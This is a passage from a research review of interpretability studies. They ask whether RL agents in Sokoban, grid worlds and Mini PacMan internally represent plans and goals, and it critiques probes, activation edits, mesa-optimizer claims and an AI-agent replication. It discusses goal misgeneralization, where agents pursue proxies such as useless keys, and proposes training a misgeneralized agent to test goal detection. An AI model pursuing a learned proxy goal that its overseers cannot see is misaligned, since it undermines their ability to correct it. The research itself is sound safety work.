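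Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model has learned from text that keys usually mean progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt. Agents in Keys and Chests also collect keys they don't need, but they do so because keys were the bottleneck during their training, which made collecting every key close to the best policy. Both agents treat keys, which are usually a means, as if they were worth having for their own sake, and behaviour alone wouldn't reveal the different causes.

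#### A map decoded from the activations

To find out what the model represents about the map, the researchers recorded its activations at the last three tokens before the reasoning began and the last three before the answer. They gave a probe these activations and the coordinates (x, y) of one square. The probe classified the square as agent, goal, wall, open floor or outside the map. The classifications for every square together formed what the researchers call a cognitive map.

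A small neural network used as a probe classified about 70% of squares correctly, and 75.7% on 11×11 maps. It found the goal square in 83% to 99% of cases, depending on map size, but also labelled several neighbouring squares as the goal. Its best single guess for the goal was on average less than two squares off, even on 15×15 maps. It was much worse at locating walls, so the activations seem to encode roughly where the agent and the goal are, but encode the obstacles between them poorly.

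A linear probe reached only 39.1% on the 11×11 maps, from which Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the map non-linearly. That conclusion doesn't follow. For each possible label, a linear probe with these inputs computes

score = w · a + u₁x + u₂y + b

where a is the list of activations and w, u₁, u₂ and b are fixed after training. The term w · a is the same for every square of a given map, while the terms with x and y are the same for every map. The probe can't combine them to express "on this map, the goal is at (3, 4)". It would fail even if two of the activations were simply the goal's coordinates. A fairer linear test would predict the goal's coordinates from the activations.

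After the model reasoned, the non-linear probe's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%. The researchers suggest that the model's activations shift from representing the map towards choosing the next move. The information may also remain available elsewhere, because the model can still access the text of the map.

The decoded maps allow a test of goal-directedness. If the model represents the goal in the wrong place, a bad move may be sensible given that representation. Arghal and colleagues compared the model's moves with the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real map were optimal on the decoded one.

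On the most maze-like maps, where there is usually one best move, the decoded map's recommendation matched the model's mistake 37.4% of the time, compared with between a quarter and a third for a randomly chosen recommendation. Averaged over the map sizes, the model's moves agreed with the real map about 87% of the time and with the decoded map about 82.5%. If the decoded maps accurately captured the model's internal representation of the map, one would expect its moves to agree better with them than with the real maps.

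The researchers attribute this to the blurring, since they had to choose one square each for the agent and the goal. When they considered the 3, 5 or 10 most likely positions instead, the decoded maps accounted for more of the moves than the real map did. But each additional position gives a move another chance to count as optimal. Repeating the test with the same number of randomly chosen nearby positions would show how much of the improvement comes from these extra chances.

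#### Plans and edits

Another probe was trained to predict the model's next ten moves at once. It predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time from the activations just before the answer, compared with 41.5% from those before the reasoning. For longer sequences, the activations from before the reasoning worked better. The probe got the first five moves all correct in 7.3% of cases and the first seven in 3.8%.

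Arghal and colleagues compare this with random guessing, which gets five moves right only about 0.1% of the time. But agents usually continue in the same direction and seldom reverse, so a guesser that picks a direction and repeats it would do far better than 0.1%, particularly on open maps. The activations probably contain some information about the route, but much less than the path channels of the Sokoban network.

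The causal evidence is weak too. The experiments replaced activations with those from a map in which the goal or the agent was somewhere else. This changed the model's moves only when done in every layer at once, and only at the tokens for the map or the token just before the answer. Editing one layer at the tokens the probes had read had no effect.

Replacing the activations for the map in every layer is close to giving the model a different map, so it reveals little about which internal representation matters. The decoded maps have therefore passed a prediction test to some extent, but not an intervention test. Even a successful edit would have shown only which square the model treats as the goal, not why it moves toward that square.

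The useless keys might be more informative. In the two-path test, researchers could look for a difference inside the model, before its first move, between runs where it goes for the key and runs where it doesn't. If editing that difference stopped the detours without hiding the key from the model, the edit would come closer to changing a goal.

### Whether the Sokoban network has an objective

Taufeeque and colleagues make the boldest claim about a learned goal. Based on FAR.AI's Sokoban network, they answer "in the affirmative" the question of whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist. They contrast the network with earlier work arguing that language-model-style networks internally optimize a regression loss, which they don't consider agentic. They regard it as unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimize a goal.

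An ordinary search program needs a way to represent states, a transition model, a heuristic for deciding what to explore, and a value function for choosing the final plan. To make their case, Taufeeque and colleagues match each of these to something in the network. The value function matters most here because it would contain the objective.

They compare the path channels to a *Q function* from reinforcement learning. Q(s, a) is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then carries on as usual. A high value in the box-right channel at some square would then mean that pushing a box right from there is a good move. As evidence, they note that activation spreads along routes from targets and obstacles, much as a planning program passes information about reward from one state to the next. They also note that this activation determines which of two competing routes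 survives.

Unlike a proper Q function, the path channels ignore the step penalty. The size of the discrepancy is easy to work out for the routes of 7 and 13 squares in the researchers' test. Suppose a single box is left, the agent pushes it all the way without walking around it, and each square takes one step. Finishing earns 1 for the box and 10 for the level. With a step penalty of 0.1 and a discount of 3% per step, the value of a route of n steps is

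Q = 11 × 0.97^(n−1) − 0.1 × (1 − 0.97^n) / 0.03

The expected reward is about 8.5 for the 7-square route and 6.5 for the 13-square one. A network that chose by expected reward should clearly prefer the shorter route, but this one took the longer route when both were equally close to completion. Taufeeque and colleagues call this difference from the training reward benign.

#### The case against calling it a value function

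A network can favor whichever route connects first without representing that as an objective. The preference could result from how routes grow and compete, with nothing in the network recording that early connection is good or comparing connection times. If "value" means whatever quantity decides the outcome, then any network in which the strongest signal wins has a value function, and the term no longer distinguishes optimizers from other networks.

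Hubinger and colleagues' original 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer is stricter than this. It requires the system to search through possible plans for ones that score highly on an objective explicitly represented inside it. They included this condition because many systems behave as if they were optimizing something without containing any such objective.

The network's critic explicitly estimates reward. But if it works by counting planned squares, as Taufeeque and colleagues think, it uses a plan that the path channels have already formed. In that case, the critic's estimate resembles the training reward but doesn't determine the plan, and the quantity that does omits part of the reward. Langosco and colleagues similarly found that in CoinRun the critic's estimates and the actor's behaviour fitted different proxies. In both cases, a researcher who looked for the agent's goal in its critic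 could be misled.

The missing step penalty is a good argument against the claim that the network represents the *training reward*, but a weaker one against the claim that it represents "boxes on targets" and searches for ways to achieve that. Breadth-first search explores outwards from the start one step at a time and stops when it first reaches the target. On a grid, it finds a shortest route without comparing the lengths of complete routes. Most computer scientists would still call it search and say that its goal is to reach the target.

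The part of the network that starts routes is the most relevant to that more modest claim. The extension kernels lengthen routes in the same way whatever is at the other end, so if the weights encode that boxes should go on targets, they probably do so in the encoder filters that respond to targets and the channels that stop routes at targets.

Researchers could test this by altering those weights to respond to a different marked square, while leaving the extension kernels unchanged. If the network then planned competent routes to the new squares, the edit would have changed its goal without removing its planning skill. That would be better evidence for a represented goal than the comparison with a Q function. A failure would be harder to interpret, because other parts of the network, such as the rules that avoid ruinous pushes, may also depend on where the targets are.

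#### A wrong goal in Sokoban

Taufeeque and colleagues hope their work will help others identify a model's goal directly, in order to monitor and correct goal misgeneralization. Their own networks can't be used to test how well this would work, because the team trained them on the intended reward, in levels with no consistent proxy for the targets.

The network's preference for routes that connect first is itself a small proxy. The researchers separated it from a preference for short routes by setting the hidden state by hand. The two might also be separated in normal play, because the weights suggest that routes extend less readily around corners than straight ahead. A short route with many corners might therefore connect later than a slightly longer one with few. If the network sometimes takes the straighter route in such levels, the proxy affects its behaviour as well as its internal dynamics.

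A larger conflict would be more useful for safety research, and the method of Abdel Sadek and colleagues would be a natural way to create one. For example, researchers could put coloured markers on all the targets in 99% of the training levels and elsewhere in the remaining 1%. If the resulting agent pushed boxes onto markers, the existing account of the weights predicts that the filters that start routes will respond more to markers than to targets. Someone who knew nothing about the training levels could then examine the weights, infer which goal the agent had learned, and check the inference by moving the markers.

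## Whether the findings hold for other networks, games and investigators

Most of the evidence for learned plans comes from two DRC(3,3) networks trained on Sokoban. The game has local rules and the networks have local filters, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes to the plans. Training other networks on Sokoban, and a DRC network on another game, helps to separate their effects.

### Sokoban networks with less recurrence or none

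Besides its main network, FAR.AI trained a feedforward ResNet and DRC(1,1), which has one recurrent layer that runs once per step. The table gives the share of levels each network solved, as reported in the weight-level study by Taufeeque and colleagues. For the recurrent networks, the second figure is the share solved with six thinking steps.

| | Unfiltered | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DRC(3,3)** | 99.3%, then 99.7% | 76.6%, then 81.3% | 42.8%, then 49.7% |
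| **DRC(1,1)** | 89.4%, then 92.6% | 28.1%, then 33.9% | 7.8%, then 9.8% |
| **ResNet** | 97.9% | 59.4% | 26.2% |

The ResNet has no memory but plays much better than the recurrent DRC(1,1). It is also much larger and deeper, so size and depth can make up for a lack of recurrence. The table also shows that the benefit from thinking time is a poor measure of how well a network plans, since DRC(1,1) gains slightly more percentage points than DRC(3,3) on medium levels but still fails two thirds of those levels.

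DRC(1,1) seems to have a short plan. In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to predict its box directions and got an F1 score of 72.3% on medium levels, compared with 86.4% for DRC(3,3) on hard ones. The probe predicted the next few box moves well and later ones less well. The decoded plan grew longer and more accurate during thinking steps, as it did in the larger network. They conclude in the appendix that this network causally represents its plan, but they describe only the probe's predictions there and no edits.

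DRC(1,1) also walks in loops early in a level, and thinking steps remove about 60% of these loops, compared with 75% for DRC(3,3). The researchers infer that more of the smaller network's loops are accidental. But each thinking step gives DRC(1,1) only one layer of computation, while DRC(3,3) gets nine, so the smaller network may need more of them.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* also covers two networks with the same serial depth as DRC(3,3). DRC(1,9) runs one layer nine times per step, and DRC(9,1) runs nine layers once. After 100 million training steps, DRC(1,9) solved 84.9% of new unfiltered levels and DRC(9,1) solved 94.2%. Probes could read box and agent directions from both networks, and edits made with the probes' weights steered both onto longer routes. Since DRC(9,1) makes only one pass per step, a network doesn't need several passes per step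 to form a plan.

In DRC(9,1), only layers 6 to 8 held a clear plan for the boxes, and only layers 8 and 9 held one for the agent. Edits to box routes worked much better in layer 6 than in layer 8, although the probe was slightly more accurate in layer 8. Bush and colleagues suggest that several layers carry the box plan but only layer 6 can change it. DRC(1,9) is a weaker case because five thinking steps let it solve only 0.8% more of the medium levels, which would be eight levels if the researchers used a sample of 1,000, as they did for their main agent.

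The feedforward network was a ResNet with 24 blocks of two convolutional layers each. A plan can develop in this network only from block to block within one forward pass, and this seems to happen. The box probe became more accurate until about the tenth block and the agent probe until about the sixteenth, after which both declined. This order fits the idea that the network computes the box routes before the agent's moves.

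Bush and colleagues also show the decoded box plan in four levels. In two of them, the plan was a complete solution by the tenth block. In one of these, the plan at the early blocks had two boxes going to the same target, and at later blocks it had changed to send the box that could reach another target there instead. This resembles the revisions in DRC(3,3), but four examples are too few to show how often it happens.

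Edits to the ResNet worked very well in the first block, even though probes were more accurate in later ones. Bush and colleagues suspect that the network forms an initial plan in the first block and then refines it. An edit that early may also act much like a change to the picture of the board, since nearly all of the network's computation comes after it. Bush and colleagues had to multiply the edits by four to get these results, and they describe the ResNet study as preliminary.

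Accounts of FAR.AI's own ResNet result differ because the 2024 paper is inconsistent. Its introduction reports a causal plan representation in the ResNet, but a later sentence states that only Finding 3, that the agent paces to gain time, holds for this network. "Finding 3" is almost certainly a misprint for Finding 1, the causally represented plan, because the ResNet has no memory and so gains nothing from pacing, and because the same sentence also misprints a range of findings that the appendix correctly gives as 1 to 3.

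### What this means for the Procgen agents

If a feedforward network can form a plan in Sokoban, a lack of recurrence can't fully explain why the Procgen work found the cheese's location represented in the network but no route to it. Mini and colleagues were looking for goals and did not probe each square for the mouse's future moves. The ResNet that Bush and colleagues studied keeps one position per square, but the maze network shrinks the image as it processes it, so a probe for the maze network would have to account for the change in scale.

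Recurrence mainly affects which experiments are possible, because thinking steps and tests of whether an edit persists require a network with memory.

The game also affects what a network learns. FAR.AI's earlier maze network was recurrent, but its mazes had no loops, so it didn't need to learn to choose between routes. The most useful missing experiment is therefore to look for representations of future moves in a feedforward maze network. The fifteen networks from Langosco and colleagues would be a natural place to start.

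### Retraining DRC(3,3)

A detailed account of one network's weights might not hold for others, so Taufeeque and colleagues examined four more DRC(3,3) networks trained from different random starting weights. They labelled channels automatically by how well each channel's activations predicted future moves, because inspecting every channel by hand would have taken too long.

The method found between 28 and 36 planning channels in each new network, compared with 38 in the original. All four had kernels that extend routes forwards and backwards. In most, the directions also competed, with negative or weaker connections from each direction to the others.

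The mechanism therefore seems to be a regular result of training this architecture on this game, though the details vary. One new network had only two long-term channels, compared with five in the original. Since these channels store later moves, a network with fewer of them may handle overlapping routes differently. Comparing channels and average weights can't show whether it does; that would require editing each network.

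### A DRC agent in Mini PacMan

Bush and colleagues also trained a DRC(3,3) on Mini PacMan, in which the agent eats food in a 13×13 maze while ghosts chase it. After the agent reaches a power pill, the ghosts flee and it can eat them for 20 steps. Mini PacMan is a grid game with local rules, like Sokoban, so it tests only whether the findings hold for a similar game.

Bush and colleagues first probed for the agent label from Sokoban, which is the direction from which the agent would next enter each square, and found little sign of it. After some experimentation, they got better results by probing for which squares the agent would use in its next 16 steps. Probes given a single square could predict this nearly as well as probes given a 3×3 patch, but predicting the direction too required the larger patch. The network may represent the squares without the directions, or it may spread the directions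 over neighbouring positions.

The decoded paths mostly formed connected routes and developed over time. They often led to a pill or an edible ghost instead of running to the end of the episode, and large parts of them changed during play. This makes sense in a game where moving ghosts soon make a long plan out of date. It also means a fixed limit of 16 steps fits the agent's plans badly, which Bush and colleagues suggest as a reason for the fairly low scores.

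This evidence is much weaker than the Sokoban evidence. The researchers settled on the label after an earlier one had failed, and they made no edits. The probe's success also has a simpler explanation. The squares an agent uses in its next 16 steps are all close to it, so a hidden state that recorded only each square's distance from the agent would help a probe. The single-square baseline, which reads the raw observation at one position, doesn't have that information.

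### Predicting actions, and look-ahead in chess

In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), Stephen Chung, Scott Niekum and David Krueger asked the more practical question of how well an observer could forecast an agent's actions. Their paper appeared before either group published its Sokoban probes in their present form. They compared explicit planners, which search a model of the game, with DRC agents and agents that do no planning. One forecasting method used the agent's internal state, meaning the explicit planner's plans or the other agents' activations. The other ran the agent forward in a learned simulation of its environment.

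The explicit planners' plans were considerably more informative than the other agents' activations. For predicting actions, they were also more robust than simulation when the learned model was poor, but results for predicting events were mixed. These findings are compatible with the later work on DRC networks, because a forecaster trained on raw activations has to learn how the network stores its plan, whereas Bush and colleagues supplied a good guess in the form of labels for each square. Chung and Krueger were co-authors of that later study.

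Bush and colleagues cite a comparison in which DRC agents outperform MuZero, a well-known explicit planner, in Sokoban. This illustrates a trade-off for safety. People can read an explicit planner's plan without any interpretability work, but the planner isn't always the best player.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues looked for planning in a much stronger player, the policy network of the leading chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The network is a transformer, the architecture that language models use, and it processes each square of the board as a separate token. In positions with one clearly best line of play, a probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Interventions showed that activations on the squares of future moves were unusually important to the network's choice of current move.

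A transformer can also store information about future moves at the squares where they will happen. But the chess engine is trained on moves chosen with the help of an explicit search, so the network may have learned to imitate the search's results. A model-free agent, by contrast, has only reward to learn from. Bush and colleagues point out that the chess study found look-ahead but did not investigate a wider capacity to plan. Taufeeque and colleagues similarly describe the study as evidence of look-ahead over a few steps, not an account of the whole algorithm.

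### AI agents repeat the Sokoban study

Findings can also depend on who investigates. The two Sokoban teams shared members and probe designs, so a new group of investigators would be a useful check. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, used language models as the investigators.

They used Station, a software environment in which several AI agents work like a small research community. Each agent chooses its own direction, runs experiments through a coding assistant and can publish papers for the others to read. For this study, a supervising agent made the others stick to a research proposal for a minimum period. Every 50 rounds, each agent also had to review its own work from the viewpoint of an outside expert.

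Each run had six agents: three Gemini 3.1 Pro, two Claude Opus 4.8 and one GPT-5.5. They received the Sokoban environment, a trained agent and the question of whether such agents form internal plans. They had no internet access and no human help during the 300 rounds. Du and Chung had already divided the original paper's main findings into 11 items, covering the probes, how plans form, and the edits. A run earned credit for an item only if its final report stated a similar finding and supported it with evidence.

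The baselines were AI Scientist-v2, which searches through a tree of possible experiments, and Codex Multiagent-v2, in which one agent delegates tasks to others. They received the same materials as Station and at least as much experiment time as Station's average of about 44 hours. The table gives the average share of items recovered over three runs.

| | Probes (4 items) | Plan formation (4) | Edits (3) | All 11 |
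|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Station** | 99.1% | 63.9% | 60.5% | 75.8% |
| **AI Scientist-v2 with Claude** | 52.8% | 0% | 0% | 19.2% |
| **AI Scientist-v2 with Gemini** | 41.7% | 8.3% | 0% | 18.2% |
| **AI Scientist-v2 with GPT** | 16.7% | 0% | 0% | 6.1% |
| **Codex Multiagent-v2** | 16.7% | 0% | 0% | 6.1% |

Without the supervisor and the periodic reviews, Station's score fell to 57.9%, with a pronounced drop in the edits. A larger budget for writing and reasoning doesn't explain its lead over the baselines. After 100 rounds, when Station had produced about as much text as Codex Multiagent-v2 did in total, it had already recovered 72.4% of the items.

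Station's agents were good at finding something to decode but worse at using it to explain how the network plans. They did not discover, for example, that plans grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. The baselines mostly failed earlier, by choosing unsuitable things to probe for, which weakened their later analyses. Bush and colleagues had a similar problem in Mini PacMan. A probe tests only for what the investigator chose to look for, so a bad first guess can make a network look as if it has no plan.

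Each run produced three reports, and GPT-5.5 graded each one three times. To check the grades, one of the original Sokoban paper's authors graded six reports without knowing which system had written them, and agreed with GPT-5.5 on 64 of 66 judgments. But four of the six reports came from the baselines, which recovered very little, and it's easy to agree that a finding is absent. The 22 judgments on Station's two reports are therefore more informative.

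The list of items also rewards copying the original method. One item requires a probe that looks at a small area, another requires edits that use the probe's weights, and a third requires levels built with both a short and a long solution. An agent that had discovered FAR.AI's path channels and edited them directly would have lost points on the second item, although those edits reveal more about the mechanism.

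The original paper may have been in some of the models' training data, since it came out in April 2025 and their knowledge cutoffs range from January 2025 to January 2026. Du and Chung acknowledge this but argue that recall alone can't explain the result, because the baselines used the same models and recovered little. Direct prompting also failed to recover most of the findings, and the grading required experimental evidence. These are good arguments against pure recall, but partial recall of the paper could still have helped an agent choose the right thing to probe for, a choice the baselines got wrong.

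The replication supports the claim that other investigators can decode plans from a trained Sokoban agent and use them to change its behaviour. It doesn't test whether a newly trained network would have such plans, because the investigating agents were given one that was already trained. It also isn't fully independent, because Chung worked on both studies.

### Carrying the methods over to language models

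Bush and colleagues think their procedure could in principle work for any model-free agent. For the game Breakout, they suggest probing for which bricks the agent will remove over the next ten hits of the ball. They also compare the Sokoban network, which replaces bad routes, to DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained largely by reinforcement learning that sometimes corrects mistakes in its written reasoning. They argue that this similarity makes the Sokoban network's mechanism worth understanding.

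Taufeeque and colleagues similarly compare their network's use of thinking time with that of recent language models. The network learned from reward alone to delay a move until its plan had improved, and the language models give better answers when they reason for longer.

Some work on language models suggests that they prepare for later output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), found that Claude 3.5 Haiku activated representations of possible rhyming words before it began a line of verse. Editing these representations changed how the line ended. This resembles the two tests for a causally represented plan, although a word at the end of a line is an end point and not a sequence of steps.

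Researchers also have good reasons to expect difficulties with other agents. Bush and colleagues assumed that their agent stores each concept at a particular position and in a form that a linear probe can read. They doubt that the first assumption holds for all agents, and suggest probing a whole layer where it fails. But whole-layer probes predicted the Sokoban agent's future actions poorly. A language model working on a software project has no board, so researchers would have to start with this less promising method or find better labels.

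In their weight-level study, Taufeeque and colleagues caution that a transformer, or a recurrent network without a map-like layout, might learn a different algorithm from DRC(3,3), and that another game might also change the result. Brandon Knutson and colleagues (2024), whose work on mazes the 2024 Sokoban paper discusses, argue that networks that repeat the same layers can generalize poorly and fail to implement correct algorithms.

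Explanations of language models also tend to cover less. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that most studies of large models explain simpler algorithms than the one they found in Sokoban. They add that Lindsey and colleagues' explanations hold only for the prompts examined, whereas an analysis of weights applies to every input. The comparison is a little generous to Taufeeque and colleagues' own work, because parts of their network also remain unexplained. But scale is a real problem, because a large language model is far too big for anyone to label by hand.

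Language-model agents also write down much of their reasoning and read it back, so part of the plan may be in the text. Editing the activations at one moment may then have little effect, because the model can recover the old plan from what it has written. Arghal and colleagues had a related problem with the edits in their grid-world study, because the model could still read the text of the map.

A sensible next experiment would change the network but keep the game. Researchers could train a transformer on Sokoban with one token per square, as in the chess network, and look for box directions at each token. They could then look for the same directions in a general language model given the same levels. If they found them in the Sokoban transformer but not in the language model, the difference would more probably come from how the two models were trained than from the transformer architecture.
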